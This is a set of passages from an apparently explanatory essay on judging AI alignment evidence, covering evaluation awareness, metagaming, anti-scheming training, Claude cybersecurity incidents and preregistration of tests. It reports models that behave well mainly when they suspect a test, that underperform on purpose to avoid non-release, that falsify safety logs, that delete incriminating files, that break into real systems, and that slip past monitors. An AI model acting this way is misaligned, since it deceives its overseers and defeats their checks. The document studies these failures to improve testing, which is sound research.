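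The same can happen with inoculation prompting, in which developers take training examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction that asks for it. The model is meant to connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. In one experiment, this worked in nine of ten training runs. But when the researchers included the instruction in the test, those nine models showed the unwanted behaviour nearly every time. Even an instruction to do the opposite sometimes triggered it.

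Two changes to training reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses instead of another model's, the original instruction triggered misconduct in 11.6% of answers, down from 21.6%. In a different model, adding written reasoning to the training examples also reduced the effect.

These results suggest that testing a fix on cases unlike the ones used to design it is not enough. The tests should also include details from any training data that might have taught the model to misbehave, such as fish or computer code. A developer can do this if it knows which data were bad. Outsiders usually don't know this, and *Conditional misalignment* warns that they are unlikely to guess the right details.

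Chat-style training seems to have worked much better for Kutasov and colleagues than for MacDiarmid and colleagues. This may be because Sonnet 4 had only lacked good safety training for work with tools, whereas MacDiarmid's models had learned from rewards to cheat on their tasks. It may be easier to fill a gap with good examples from elsewhere than to remove a habit that training has rewarded. This explanation also fits the finding that 2% of conflicting examples overrode the charter, but nobody has tested it directly.

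### Incidents as new evidence

Even new test scenarios depend on what researchers can imagine, so incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

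Anthropic identified two faults. The models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which it calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both in earlier models, but it did not learn from those cases or from its pre-release checks how serious the misconduct could become under other conditions. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

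#### A useful fix that the tests did not reward

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, shows how a developer can undervalue a technique. When training the first version, Anthropic included some tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out when training the second version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable.

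After the incidents, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The new copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Its tests at the time could not show the benefit clearly because they did not cover the conditions in which it mattered most.

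The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better, averaging about 1.7 and 1.6 on the same scale. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the incidents, so it could not have chosen its earlier training changes by their effect on this measure. The improvement is therefore use-novel evidence that more general changes carried over. However, the researchers had built the twelve scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other models. Some of the newer models' advantage could come from this selection, as in the search by Lynch and colleagues.

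#### Missing denominators

An incident proves that a failure can happen, but to estimate how often it does, we also need to know how many runs could have produced it. Anthropic first found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs with the same conditions as those six, because many of the others may have had a clear target and a permitted solution. If only 60 runs had shared the conditions of those six, the rate among them would have been 10%.

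The first review had also missed some transcripts that later turned out to contain the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. That is reassuring about the number of incidents, but dividing four by 481 million would give a rate of little use, because the collection included many tests and training tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

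Researchers can deliberately create the dangerous conditions in simulations. Anthropic built a simulated version of the cybersecurity exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. A 31% rate would mean about 3 severe failures per 10,000 tasks if the conditions arose in one task in a thousand, or about 3 per 10 million if they arose in one task in a million.

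A developer can estimate how often common failures occur from a representative sample of real conversations, like the one Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI. For failures that need a rare combination of circumstances, the developer must estimate both how often those circumstances occur and how the model behaves when they do.

Incidents can also be hard to count because monitors miss them. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A low reported incident count is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the monitors have also done well on failures they weren't designed to catch.

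#### From incident to known case

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that flawed training tasks, particularly ones a model could complete only by cheating, contributed to incidents of model misconduct. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and interfered with its own reward, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is evidence that flawed tasks can cause serious misconduct, but it does not prove that they caused these incidents. Anthropic warns that future incidents may involve different behaviour and causes.

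Anthropic now routinely tests models before release with simulations based on the incidents. These will help it notice if the same problem returns. But the incidents are now known, and the simulations will become a development set if researchers revise the next model's training until it passes them. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

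## When the model itself recognises the test

The incidents that Anthropic turned into simulations are now old evidence for its researchers, and they may become old evidence for its models too. Published scenarios can contaminate a later model's training data. Developers also write training scenarios to correct problems the tests revealed, and these scenarios can resemble the tests.

In his November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an unreleased OpenAI model. The model often wrote that it remembered similar tasks, such as ones in which ChatGPT had to choose between honesty and misreporting. It may have made up these memories, but it had learned what such tests are like.

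A test can still be informative when the model has seen it before, because the model may respond to a scenario it read during training as it would to any other. The model may also recognise that the situation is probably a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness whether or not the model mentions it. This need not change its behaviour either, just as a cashier who guesses that a customer is a mystery shopper may serve her as he serves everyone else. A pass becomes a poor guide to real use only if the model behaves better *because* it has seen the case or suspects a test.

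If M's model admits tool failures only when it suspects a test, the 200 passes are almost no evidence about how it treats users. Test recognition is another rival explanation of the clean score that Eva and Hartmann would want the developer to rule out. It is harder to rule out than memorised names or phrases, because it could also explain a pass on scenarios the model has never seen.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

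In automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by more than 50% over Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's main measure of misaligned behaviour. But the model's *System Card* (2025), the safety report Anthropic published at its release, also describes how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. In one audit, a simulated user kept switching between strong, opposite political opinions. The model objected that people don't change their minds like this and said it thought the user was testing it.

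Refusals or remarks of this kind appeared in about 13% of the audit transcripts. Outside testers found higher rates in an early version of the model. In scenarios from the UK's AI Security Institute, the model mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research found clear references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked models directly whether a situation was a test or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. It may have become more likely to mention being tested without becoming much better at recognising tests.

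#### Suppressing the signs of recognition

To find out whether recognition affected the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, some with a recognisable meaning. They compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On tests for misconduct, patterns linked to fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most during training. The researchers saw little change on ordinary documents.

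They then chose ten such patterns and four other internal signals that they had found by comparing the model's activity on contrasting statements, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They suppressed these 14 signals one at a time while the model took the tests.

| Test | How often the model normally voiced suspicion | Normal misconduct | Misconduct with a signal suppressed |
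|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios much like its training data | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the signal |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the scenarios that resembled its training data, suppressing any of the 14 signals made the model voice suspicion less often, and suppressing some of them led to misconduct. Suppressing ten random patterns led to no misconduct, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the result. In one scenario, the model could delete files that would incriminate it. It normally refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted them when one of the signals was suppressed. This suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model does not mention it.

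#### How much of the improvement this explains

Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios that resembled Sonnet 4.5's training data. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the test raised its rate from 0% to 8 or 9%, which at face value means that recognition accounts for at least 70% of its improvement over Sonnet 4 on this test. That share is probably too high, because the 8 or 9% comes from the most effective of 14 interventions. Most of the others produced rates between 1% and 5%, or no misbehaviour.

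In the research-sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, and suppressing recognition of the test brought back only a small part of that misbehaviour. But the researchers may have weakened recognition without removing it, in which case the rates measured under suppression are too low. The intervention may also have impaired the model's reasoning in ways that random patterns did not.

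Anthropic concludes that recognition explains part of the improvement but not all of it. In an experiment on the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, suppressing recognition raised misconduct much more than it did in the final version, sometimes above the rate for Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in some way that did not depend on recognising tests. Anthropic adds that recognition could affect behaviour without any scheming by the model, for instance by reminding it of its ethical principles.

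That conclusion seems fair for the model as a whole. But the clean score on the 100 scenarios is weak evidence by itself, because the model had trained on very similar scenarios, usually suspected it was being tested, and sometimes misbehaved when researchers suppressed the signs of suspicion.

### Whether training on near-copies was the cause

One explanation is that Anthropic accidentally taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests by training it on near-copies of the blackmail test and similar tests. The right response in these scenarios is nearly always to refuse a tempting but unethical action. A model could learn to refuse because the action is harmful, or to refuse because the scenario looks staged and staged scenarios call for good behaviour. Training reinforces both equally, since they lead to the same response.

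Some of the evidence fits. The signs of recognition grew stronger during training, and the model voiced suspicion very often in scenarios like those it had trained on. Anthropic expected the recognition to be connected to the model's wider training on behaviours similar to the ones tested.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, was released two months later and provided a partial check. According to its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic left out the types of training it suspected of causing the behaviour, including the near-copies. If near-copies had been the only cause, the new model should have voiced suspicion much less often. An early version did, but the rate rose during training and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5.

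Hobbhahn takes this as evidence that recognition emerges by default when developers train modern models with reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 may not support so strong a conclusion. Anthropic suspects that another part of its alignment training contributed by teaching the model to consider why a user might be making a request, since one possible reason is to test the model. Near-copies are clearly not the only cause of recognition, but they may have contributed to it in Sonnet 4.5.

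Recognition also seems to have affected Opus 4.5's behaviour less. When researchers suppressed signs of recognition, the model's scores on two of the three misconduct tests did not change, and blackmail increased only slightly. Misconduct in the audits rose modestly, but suppressing random patterns also produced part of this increase. The comparison between the two models is rough because the experiments differed in their details. It is possible that training on near-copies does more to make a model's good behaviour depend on suspecting a test than to make the model suspect one.

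### Training models not to act covertly

Training that does not closely resemble the tests could also teach a model to recognise them. In another 2025 talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as strategic lying, secretly breaking a rule and leaving out important information to achieve a goal.

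The researchers wrote a short set of principles, beginning with a ban on covert actions and deception. They collected examples in which a model was given these principles, cited them in its reasoning and behaved well. They then trained the models on these examples with the principles removed from the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the models' actions, not their reasoning.

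The anti-scheming training tasks all had the same basic plot, in which the model could succeed only by breaking a rule. The researchers mixed in near-identical tasks that it could complete honestly, so that it could not do well by refusing everything. The test used 26 different environments and many other kinds of misconduct, such as sabotage, cheating and deliberately performing badly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. People read the reasoning in every flagged case and counted only unambiguous ones. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser definition would roughly double all these rates.

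This test is much more varied than M's 200 scenarios, and a fix tied to one plot would probably have failed it. But all the environments were tests of deception, so a model that had learned to be honest whenever it suspected such a test could have passed them all. A new dataset, format or kind of misconduct does not remove this problem.

#### How far recognition could explain the fall

After training, the rate at which the models voiced suspicions of being tested rose from about 2% to about 5%, even though the researchers had left out every training example that mentioned a test. Even if every extra run in which o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have ended in a covert action, this would explain only about 3 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions, or less than a quarter. Recognition that the model did not put into words could explain more.

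The researchers also measured the effect of recognition by editing the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test and letting the model continue raised the rate of covert actions from 13% to 24%. Adding such remarks to reasoning that had none lowered the rate from 24% to 18%. So believing it was in a test made the model behave better, but it usually avoided covert actions even without voicing that belief, and sometimes took them even when it did.

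Hobbhahn thinks that recognition very probably explains some of the fall but not all of it, which is reasonable. The training seems to have produced a real improvement, and the 0.4% figure probably overstates it somewhat.

### When a model thinks about its grader

OpenAI later traced where this kind of reasoning came from. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) borrows a term from tabletop games, where players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the story. A model metagames when it reasons about grading, rewards or oversight that are not part of the scenario. It may do so in training, tests or real use, and it may be wrong about what the grader rewards.

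The study examined the part of o3's training in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model more capable, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model had not trained on any alignment scenarios, so training on near-copies can't explain the rise. On tests of ability, it never mentioned being in an alignment test, but metagaming in general also increased.

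As the model became more aware of being tested, its misconduct stayed about as high or increased in many of the alignment tests. Recognising a test helps a model pass only if it also works out what the test rewards and acts accordingly. Like Anthropic, OpenAI also tried suppressing and strengthening signs of recognition, with mixed results. Sometimes suppressing and strengthening them both removed the misconduct, which suggests that the model was not making exactly the distinction between tests and real use.

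#### Two explanations for a good score

Between the end of that stage and release, o3 went through further training, including alignment training. In a test where a model could falsify safety logs to avoid a penalty, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI could not yet tell which, and both explanations predict these scores about equally well.

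The training worked less well in a test where a high score would stop the model's release. The share of runs in which the model underperformed on purpose rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. These figures come from different models, so they are not directly comparable with the test results. Still, if thoughts about a grader influence a model's behaviour, and the model has them far more often in tests than in ordinary use, the tests will poorly predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

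#### Turning caught misconduct into tests

The study also identifies a risk in the usual practice of turning failures into test cases. Developers can build tests only from the misconduct they catch, so revising a model until it passes may favour models that behave well only where they expect to be watched.

Suppose a model misbehaves 200 times a month, 100 times in conversations that a monitor checks and 100 times in conversations that nobody checks. The developer turns the 100 cases the monitor catches into tests and trains the model until it passes. A model that had learned to behave well only when it expected a monitor would pass every test. The developer would also see no more failures in monitored conversations, which would seem to confirm that the fix had worked, while the other 100 failures continued every month.

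Nobody has shown that this has happened with a released model. But the possibility is another reason, besides the designers' own knowledge of the cases, to discount a model's pass on failures that were already caught. OpenAI says it has become much more cautious about overfitting to tests made from real conversations, but still thinks they are worth running.

### Making tests look like real use

A more direct response is to build tests that models can't distinguish from ordinary work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They adapted the auditing tool Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, at work inside an AI company. In the original version of Petri, the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake replies.

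To measure the improvement, they took records of their own staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks and had the auditor simulate the same tasks from scratch. They then showed models a real record next to a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

The sabotage tests, in which the model had to help with safety research that might change its own values or reduce its independence, were still easy to recognise. Models often identified them as tests because the stakes were so high, no matter how realistic the setting was. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by a poor simulation from suspicion caused by the task itself.

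If a model suspects a test because of the task itself, the test may still predict its behaviour, since the same strange request would presumably make it just as suspicious in real use. This argument works only if such requests come up in real use and look much the same there. Developers probably do not yet give models many of the tasks that worry safety researchers most, so nobody can check whether the argument holds for those tasks.

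Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks, which left fewer chances to observe sabotage. When a model mentioned a test, the auditor could go back and try another approach. This makes the final conversation look more convincing, but it may partly select for conversations in which the model was suspicious and the auditor failed to notice.

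Hobbhahn doubts that making tests more realistic can solve the problem for long, because more capable models will find the remaining clues. A test may also have to match a model's mistaken beliefs. One OpenAI model was sure that the next model would be GPT-5, so it did not believe in the successor that a scenario described, and the testers had to change the whole set-up.

M's developer has an easier task than the institute, because tools fail every day in ordinary office work. It can take real conversations in which a search or file tool failed, check how often the assistant told the truth, and compare that rate with the rate in its test scenarios. If the retrained model is honest in both, evaluation awareness is no longer a serious rival explanation for M's clean score. This comparison isn't possible for blackmail or sabotage, because they are rare in real use.

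### Claude models in 2026

Test recognition also complicated the results for later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing signs that the model recognised a test made it modestly more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may be more helpful to criminals in real use than in tests, or wondering about a test may be part of how it spots suspicious requests, in which case it would do the same in real use. The test results would be misleading only under the first interpretation.

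Recognition has also proved difficult to measure. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its recent predecessors, but that results from Petri suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the problem, partly because reading a model's written reasoning misses anything it doesn't write down. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

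In the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and took real systems for a simulation. Training a model to be less suspicious of tests might help here, but the model would also need to act carefully when it can't tell whether a situation is real.

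## A worked calculation of how much credit to give

The researchers who made M knew the 200 scenarios and kept revising until M passed them, and their model may also recognise when it is being tested. Bayes' theorem can combine all of this into one estimate of how likely M is to be a broad fix. All the probabilities here are invented, but the steps would be the same with real ones.

### From the prior to a fresh test

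Suppose an assessor knows how the researchers made M but has not yet heard its final score. She gives a probability of 0.20 to M being a broad fix and 0.80 to its being a narrow one. She thinks a broad fix would have a 0.95 chance of passing all 200 scenarios. A narrow fix would have a 0.80 chance, because the researchers tuned M to those scenarios. When she hears that M passed, she calculates:

- broad, and passes: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19
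- narrow, and passes: 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64
- probability that M is broad, given the pass: 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.64) = 0.23

The 200 passes raise her confidence by three percentage points. A strict reader, who gives known cases no credit, stays at 0.20. A careless reader forgets that the researchers used the scenarios to design the technique, and assumes that a narrow fix would have only a 0.15 chance of passing them. That gives a confidence of 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.12), or 0.61.

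People outside the company then write a fresh test based on the unread contract. The assessor gives a broad fix a 0.90 chance of passing and a narrow fix a 0.15 chance. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of a broad fix by 6, and a failure divides them by 8.5.

| Reader | After the known cases | If M passes the fresh test | If M fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Assessor | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
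| Careless | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The careless reader reaches 0.90 by counting the known cases as another fresh test. The strict reader gets close to the right answer, but only because the researchers had tuned M so heavily that its passes carried little information.

The AI Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives a simpler example of a similar gap. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer saves the test for the end and discards any model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and passing is easy to learn, the chance is probably still about 10%.

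The post compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob does the same but puts the sentence on a poster beforehand, so anyone can look up the translation. The situation of M's researchers was between Alice's and Bob's, since they never trained the model on the scenarios but did read transcripts of its failures.

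### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | After the known cases | After a pass on the fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Fewer design choices | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| A known mechanism | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Ten near-identical fresh cases, counted as independent | 0.23 | over 0.9999999 |
| A model that may recognise tests | 0.22 | 0.50 |

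If there had been fewer design choices, such as the five penalty settings in the earlier example, a narrow fix might have had a 0.40 chance of passing instead of 0.80. The known cases would then deserve significant credit, and the strict reader's 0.20 would be much too low.

Knowing the mechanism raises the prior. Suppose measurements inside the model suggest that the training weakened a general tendency to hide bad news, and the assessor therefore starts with a prior of 0.50. This evidence must not come from the 200 passes, or she would be counting them twice.

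The absurd figure in the table comes from treating similar cases as independent. Suppose the outsiders write ten contract scenarios that differ only in what the contract is about. Multiplying the odds by 6 for each pass would multiply them by about 60 million in total. But a narrow fix that covers one of these scenarios will probably cover them all, so ten passes are little more evidence than one, and the probability should stay near 0.64. Passing three fresh tests with different plots would be much stronger evidence. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 6 and the results were independent, passing all three would raise the probability to about 0.98.

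To allow for test recognition, the assessor moves 0.10 of her prior from a narrow fix to test-only honesty, where the model is honest only when it suspects a test. Such a model would do as well as a broad fix on both tests. After both passes, the probability of a broad fix is 0.50, and the probability of test-only honesty has risen from 0.10 to 0.25. More tests of the same kind could never raise the probability of a broad fix above 0.67, because it started out twice as likely as test-only honesty and these tests can't distinguish the two. Checking how the model behaves in real conversations might distinguish them.

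### Which input matters most

The assessor can also vary each number over a range that seems plausible and see how far the final answer of 0.64 moves.

| Input | Range | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that M is broad | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| Chance that a narrow fix passes the fresh test | 0.60 to 0.05 | 0.31 to 0.84 |
| Chance that a narrow fix passes the known cases | 0.95 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.78 |
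| Chance that a broad fix passes the fresh test | 0.70 to 0.99 | 0.58 to 0.66 |

The prior matters most, closely followed by the chance that a narrow fix passes the fresh test. The developer has more control over that chance than over the prior, because it can ask for a test that a narrow fix is less likely to pass. Without a fresh test, the chance that a narrow fix passes the known cases matters much more, and careless readers get that number wrong.

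A developer could estimate the prior from its records of earlier techniques, by counting how many later worked on new kinds of case. The count would have to include techniques it abandoned. Until such records exist, the single-benchmark experiments by Chen and colleagues are a reason to start with a low prior for a fix designed around one plot.

A narrow fix's chance of passing each test depends on how many versions the researchers tried and what they saw between versions. The developer could also measure this chance by making narrow fixes on purpose. It could train 20 copies of the original model to confess only when a tool has failed, revise each as it revised M, and count how many pass each test. To measure a broad fix's chance, it would need techniques that have already held up in long and varied use. Few such techniques exist, but the broad fix's chance is the input that matters least.

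The same records would help correct for dependence between cases. If two scenarios nearly always pass or fail together across many versions and techniques, they should count as little more than one.

### What a study should record

To make this calculation possible, a study of an alignment technique should record four things:

- **When each case became known, and to whom.** For M, the researchers had all 200 scenarios before they wrote the first version. An old complaint about a contract may have been in the company's files without any of them having read it.
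- **Which results shaped the design.** They read 60 transcripts before writing the second version and 12 before the third.
- **How many variants they tried.** This includes abandoned versions and repeated runs of the same version.
- **What they predicted in advance.** They might write, before the fresh test, that M will admit to not having read the contract in at least 95 of 100 runs.

If the record doesn't show whether a case shaped the design, an assessor can follow Douglas and Magnus and treat it as an accommodation.

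Repeated runs are easy to leave out because nothing about the technique has changed. Chen and colleagues caught their AI agents cheating 39 times, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Their system also had a monitor compare each method's written description with its code, and it rejected any method whose description left out an important detail. A human team could have a colleague do the same.

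Some studies of AI systems already keep parts of such a record. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing personalised content, limited the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. Once the researchers had revealed the formal test set, they could not tune a later version on it and then present the same test set again as independent evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, records whether a test's developers published a dated plan before building it.

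### Evidence from preregistration

Preregistration means writing down hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. It is now common in medicine and psychology, where researchers had often tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* cites a simulation in which flexibility in five research choices raised the rate of false positives from 5% to over 60%.

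The most striking evidence in its favour comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which had declared that outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials showed a benefit on some other measure, which their researchers might have presented as the main result without that declaration. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and the newer treatments may have been less effective.

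In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared preregistered studies of alleged psychic powers with other studies published over the same period. The data supported 16% of the hypotheses in the preregistered studies and 46.6% in the others. The field is useful for this comparison because nearly all its positive results are false if psychic powers don't exist. In that case, chance alone should produce support for about 5% of hypotheses, so preregistration apparently left some problems in place. Researchers also chose whether to preregister, and some registered studies never reported results.

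Other evidence is less favourable. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones. The average share of positive results was almost identical, at 0.69 and 0.68, though the preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and researchers frequently departed from them without saying so.

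These findings are compatible if the benefit depends on how detailed a plan is and whether anyone checks it. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) found no sign that registration alone helped in economics, but they found signs of improvement when researchers also filed an analysis plan. The registry that Wiseman and Watt studied reviews every plan for a confirmatory study, and its administrators asked for changes to almost all of them.

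#### Plans for AI experiments

Preregistration is rare in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require it, and that researchers in other fields recommend it even though they find it can add stress and lengthen projects. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, disagrees with critics who call it pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many set-ups and report only one. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other choices. The results ranged from a strong drift towards the number to a strong drift away from it.

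Vaccaro's template also has a field for how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried beforehand, which is close to what someone assessing M needs to know. A plan can't make the 200 scenarios fresh evidence again, but it can set the conditions of the next test in advance.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation and shows it is feasible by preregistering a study of 60,112 scored responses. Safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, though the study also scored the two versions differently. Replacing the AI grader with a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. A plan for testing M should therefore specify the exact format and grader as well as the scenarios.

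The study also shows a drawback of planning ahead, which is that the plan can contain mistakes. Gringras had registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, then realised that they tested factual recall. He added a proper sycophancy test in a public addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison. Openly correcting a mistake in this way is much better than following the plan to the end.

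Preregistration cannot stop a developer from choosing an easy test. Maziarz warns that researchers can choose in advance the design most likely to give the result they want. M's developer could register a test about failed tools and correctly predict a pass, but learn almost nothing about unread contracts.

### Sealed tests and outside authors

A developer can guard against this by having outsiders write the fresh test and keep it sealed until M is final. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that scientific journals could hold researchers' sealed data and run the final check themselves. An independent evaluator could do the same for safety tests.

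Writing a sealed test takes time and money. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, and at that rate ten outsiders working an eight-hour day would cost $12,000. That is little for a large company but a lot for a small research group. Outsiders may also misunderstand the failure or write scenarios with no clear right answer. The designers can't catch these mistakes because they can't see the test, so the outsiders should first try it on an unrelated model and check the grades by hand.

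Each use also makes the test less valuable, so its keeper must limit the number of attempts. Suppose the developer may submit several versions of M and learns only whether each one passed. How much this weakens the test depends on whether the versions' chances of being broad are linked. If each version is a new idea with its own 0.20 chance of being broad, the one that passes still has a 0.64 chance of being broad, however many failed before it. This is why the Alignment Forum post raises little concern about discarding models and trying again.

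But successive versions of M share a diagnosis and most of their training examples. If that approach can produce only narrow fixes, every version will be narrow, though each still has a 0.15 chance of passing by luck. The developer would then have a 39% chance of at least one pass in three attempts and 80% in ten. An assessor who hears only that some version passed should put the probability of a broad fix at 0.43 if the limit was three attempts, and 0.27 if it was ten. Commenters on the post also worry that a developer's ideas may nearly all work or nearly all fail. One or two attempts seems a sensible limit for a small test. Thresholdout allows more queries but needs far more cases than safety tests usually have.

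### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has measured the chance that a narrow fix passes the contract test, so the second decimal place in 0.64 is not reliable. But anyone who decides whether to trust M relies on estimates like this, even without writing them down. The strict reader assumes that a narrow fix was exactly as likely as a broad one to pass the known cases, and the careless reader assumes that it was about six times less likely. These are also guesses, and M's history is evidence against both.

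An assessor can report a range instead. Suppose the prior and the chance that a narrow fix passes the fresh test could each be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. The final probability then lies between 0.28 and 0.82, which is a wide range but excludes the careless reader's 0.90.

The developer can narrow the range by testing models that it has deliberately made bad. The post *calibrating alignment evals* suggests using such models to measure a test's sensitivity, which is the share of bad models it catches. It notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. In M's case, passing a fresh test that catches 60% of narrow fixes would raise the probability of a broad fix only to 0.40, while passing one that catches 99% would raise it to 0.96.

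If 3 of the 20 deliberately narrow fixes passed the fresh test, the best estimate of their pass rate would be the 0.15 used here. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.38, which puts the final probability between 0.41 and 0.89. Fixes that are narrow on purpose may also be easier to catch than ones that are narrow by accident. Even measured inputs would therefore leave much doubt, but the developer would know how much and could reduce it by making more deliberately narrow fixes.

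### The objection that withholding failures could make models less safe

A sealed test may contain failures that the company already knows about but has hidden from M's designers. If the designers had seen them, they might have built a better fix. This is a stronger objection, because we can have high confidence in a technique that is still worse than it could have been.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, gives the right way to weigh two effects of showing designers a test. Doing so can make a good result more likely while making a pass weaker evidence of one. The odds of a good result after a pass depend on both effects, so neither showing designers every test nor hiding every test is always best.

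Suppose showing the designers all the known failures, including the contract cases, would raise the prior probability of a broad fix from 0.20 to 0.40. The developer would then have no fresh test, and a narrow fix would still have a 0.80 chance of passing the known cases. With either approach, the developer releases a model only if it passes every available test.

| In 100 attempts | Broad fixes released | Narrow fixes released | Nothing released |
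|---|---|---|---|
| Show the designers everything | 38 | 48 | 14 |
| Keep the contract cases sealed | 17 | 10 | 73 |

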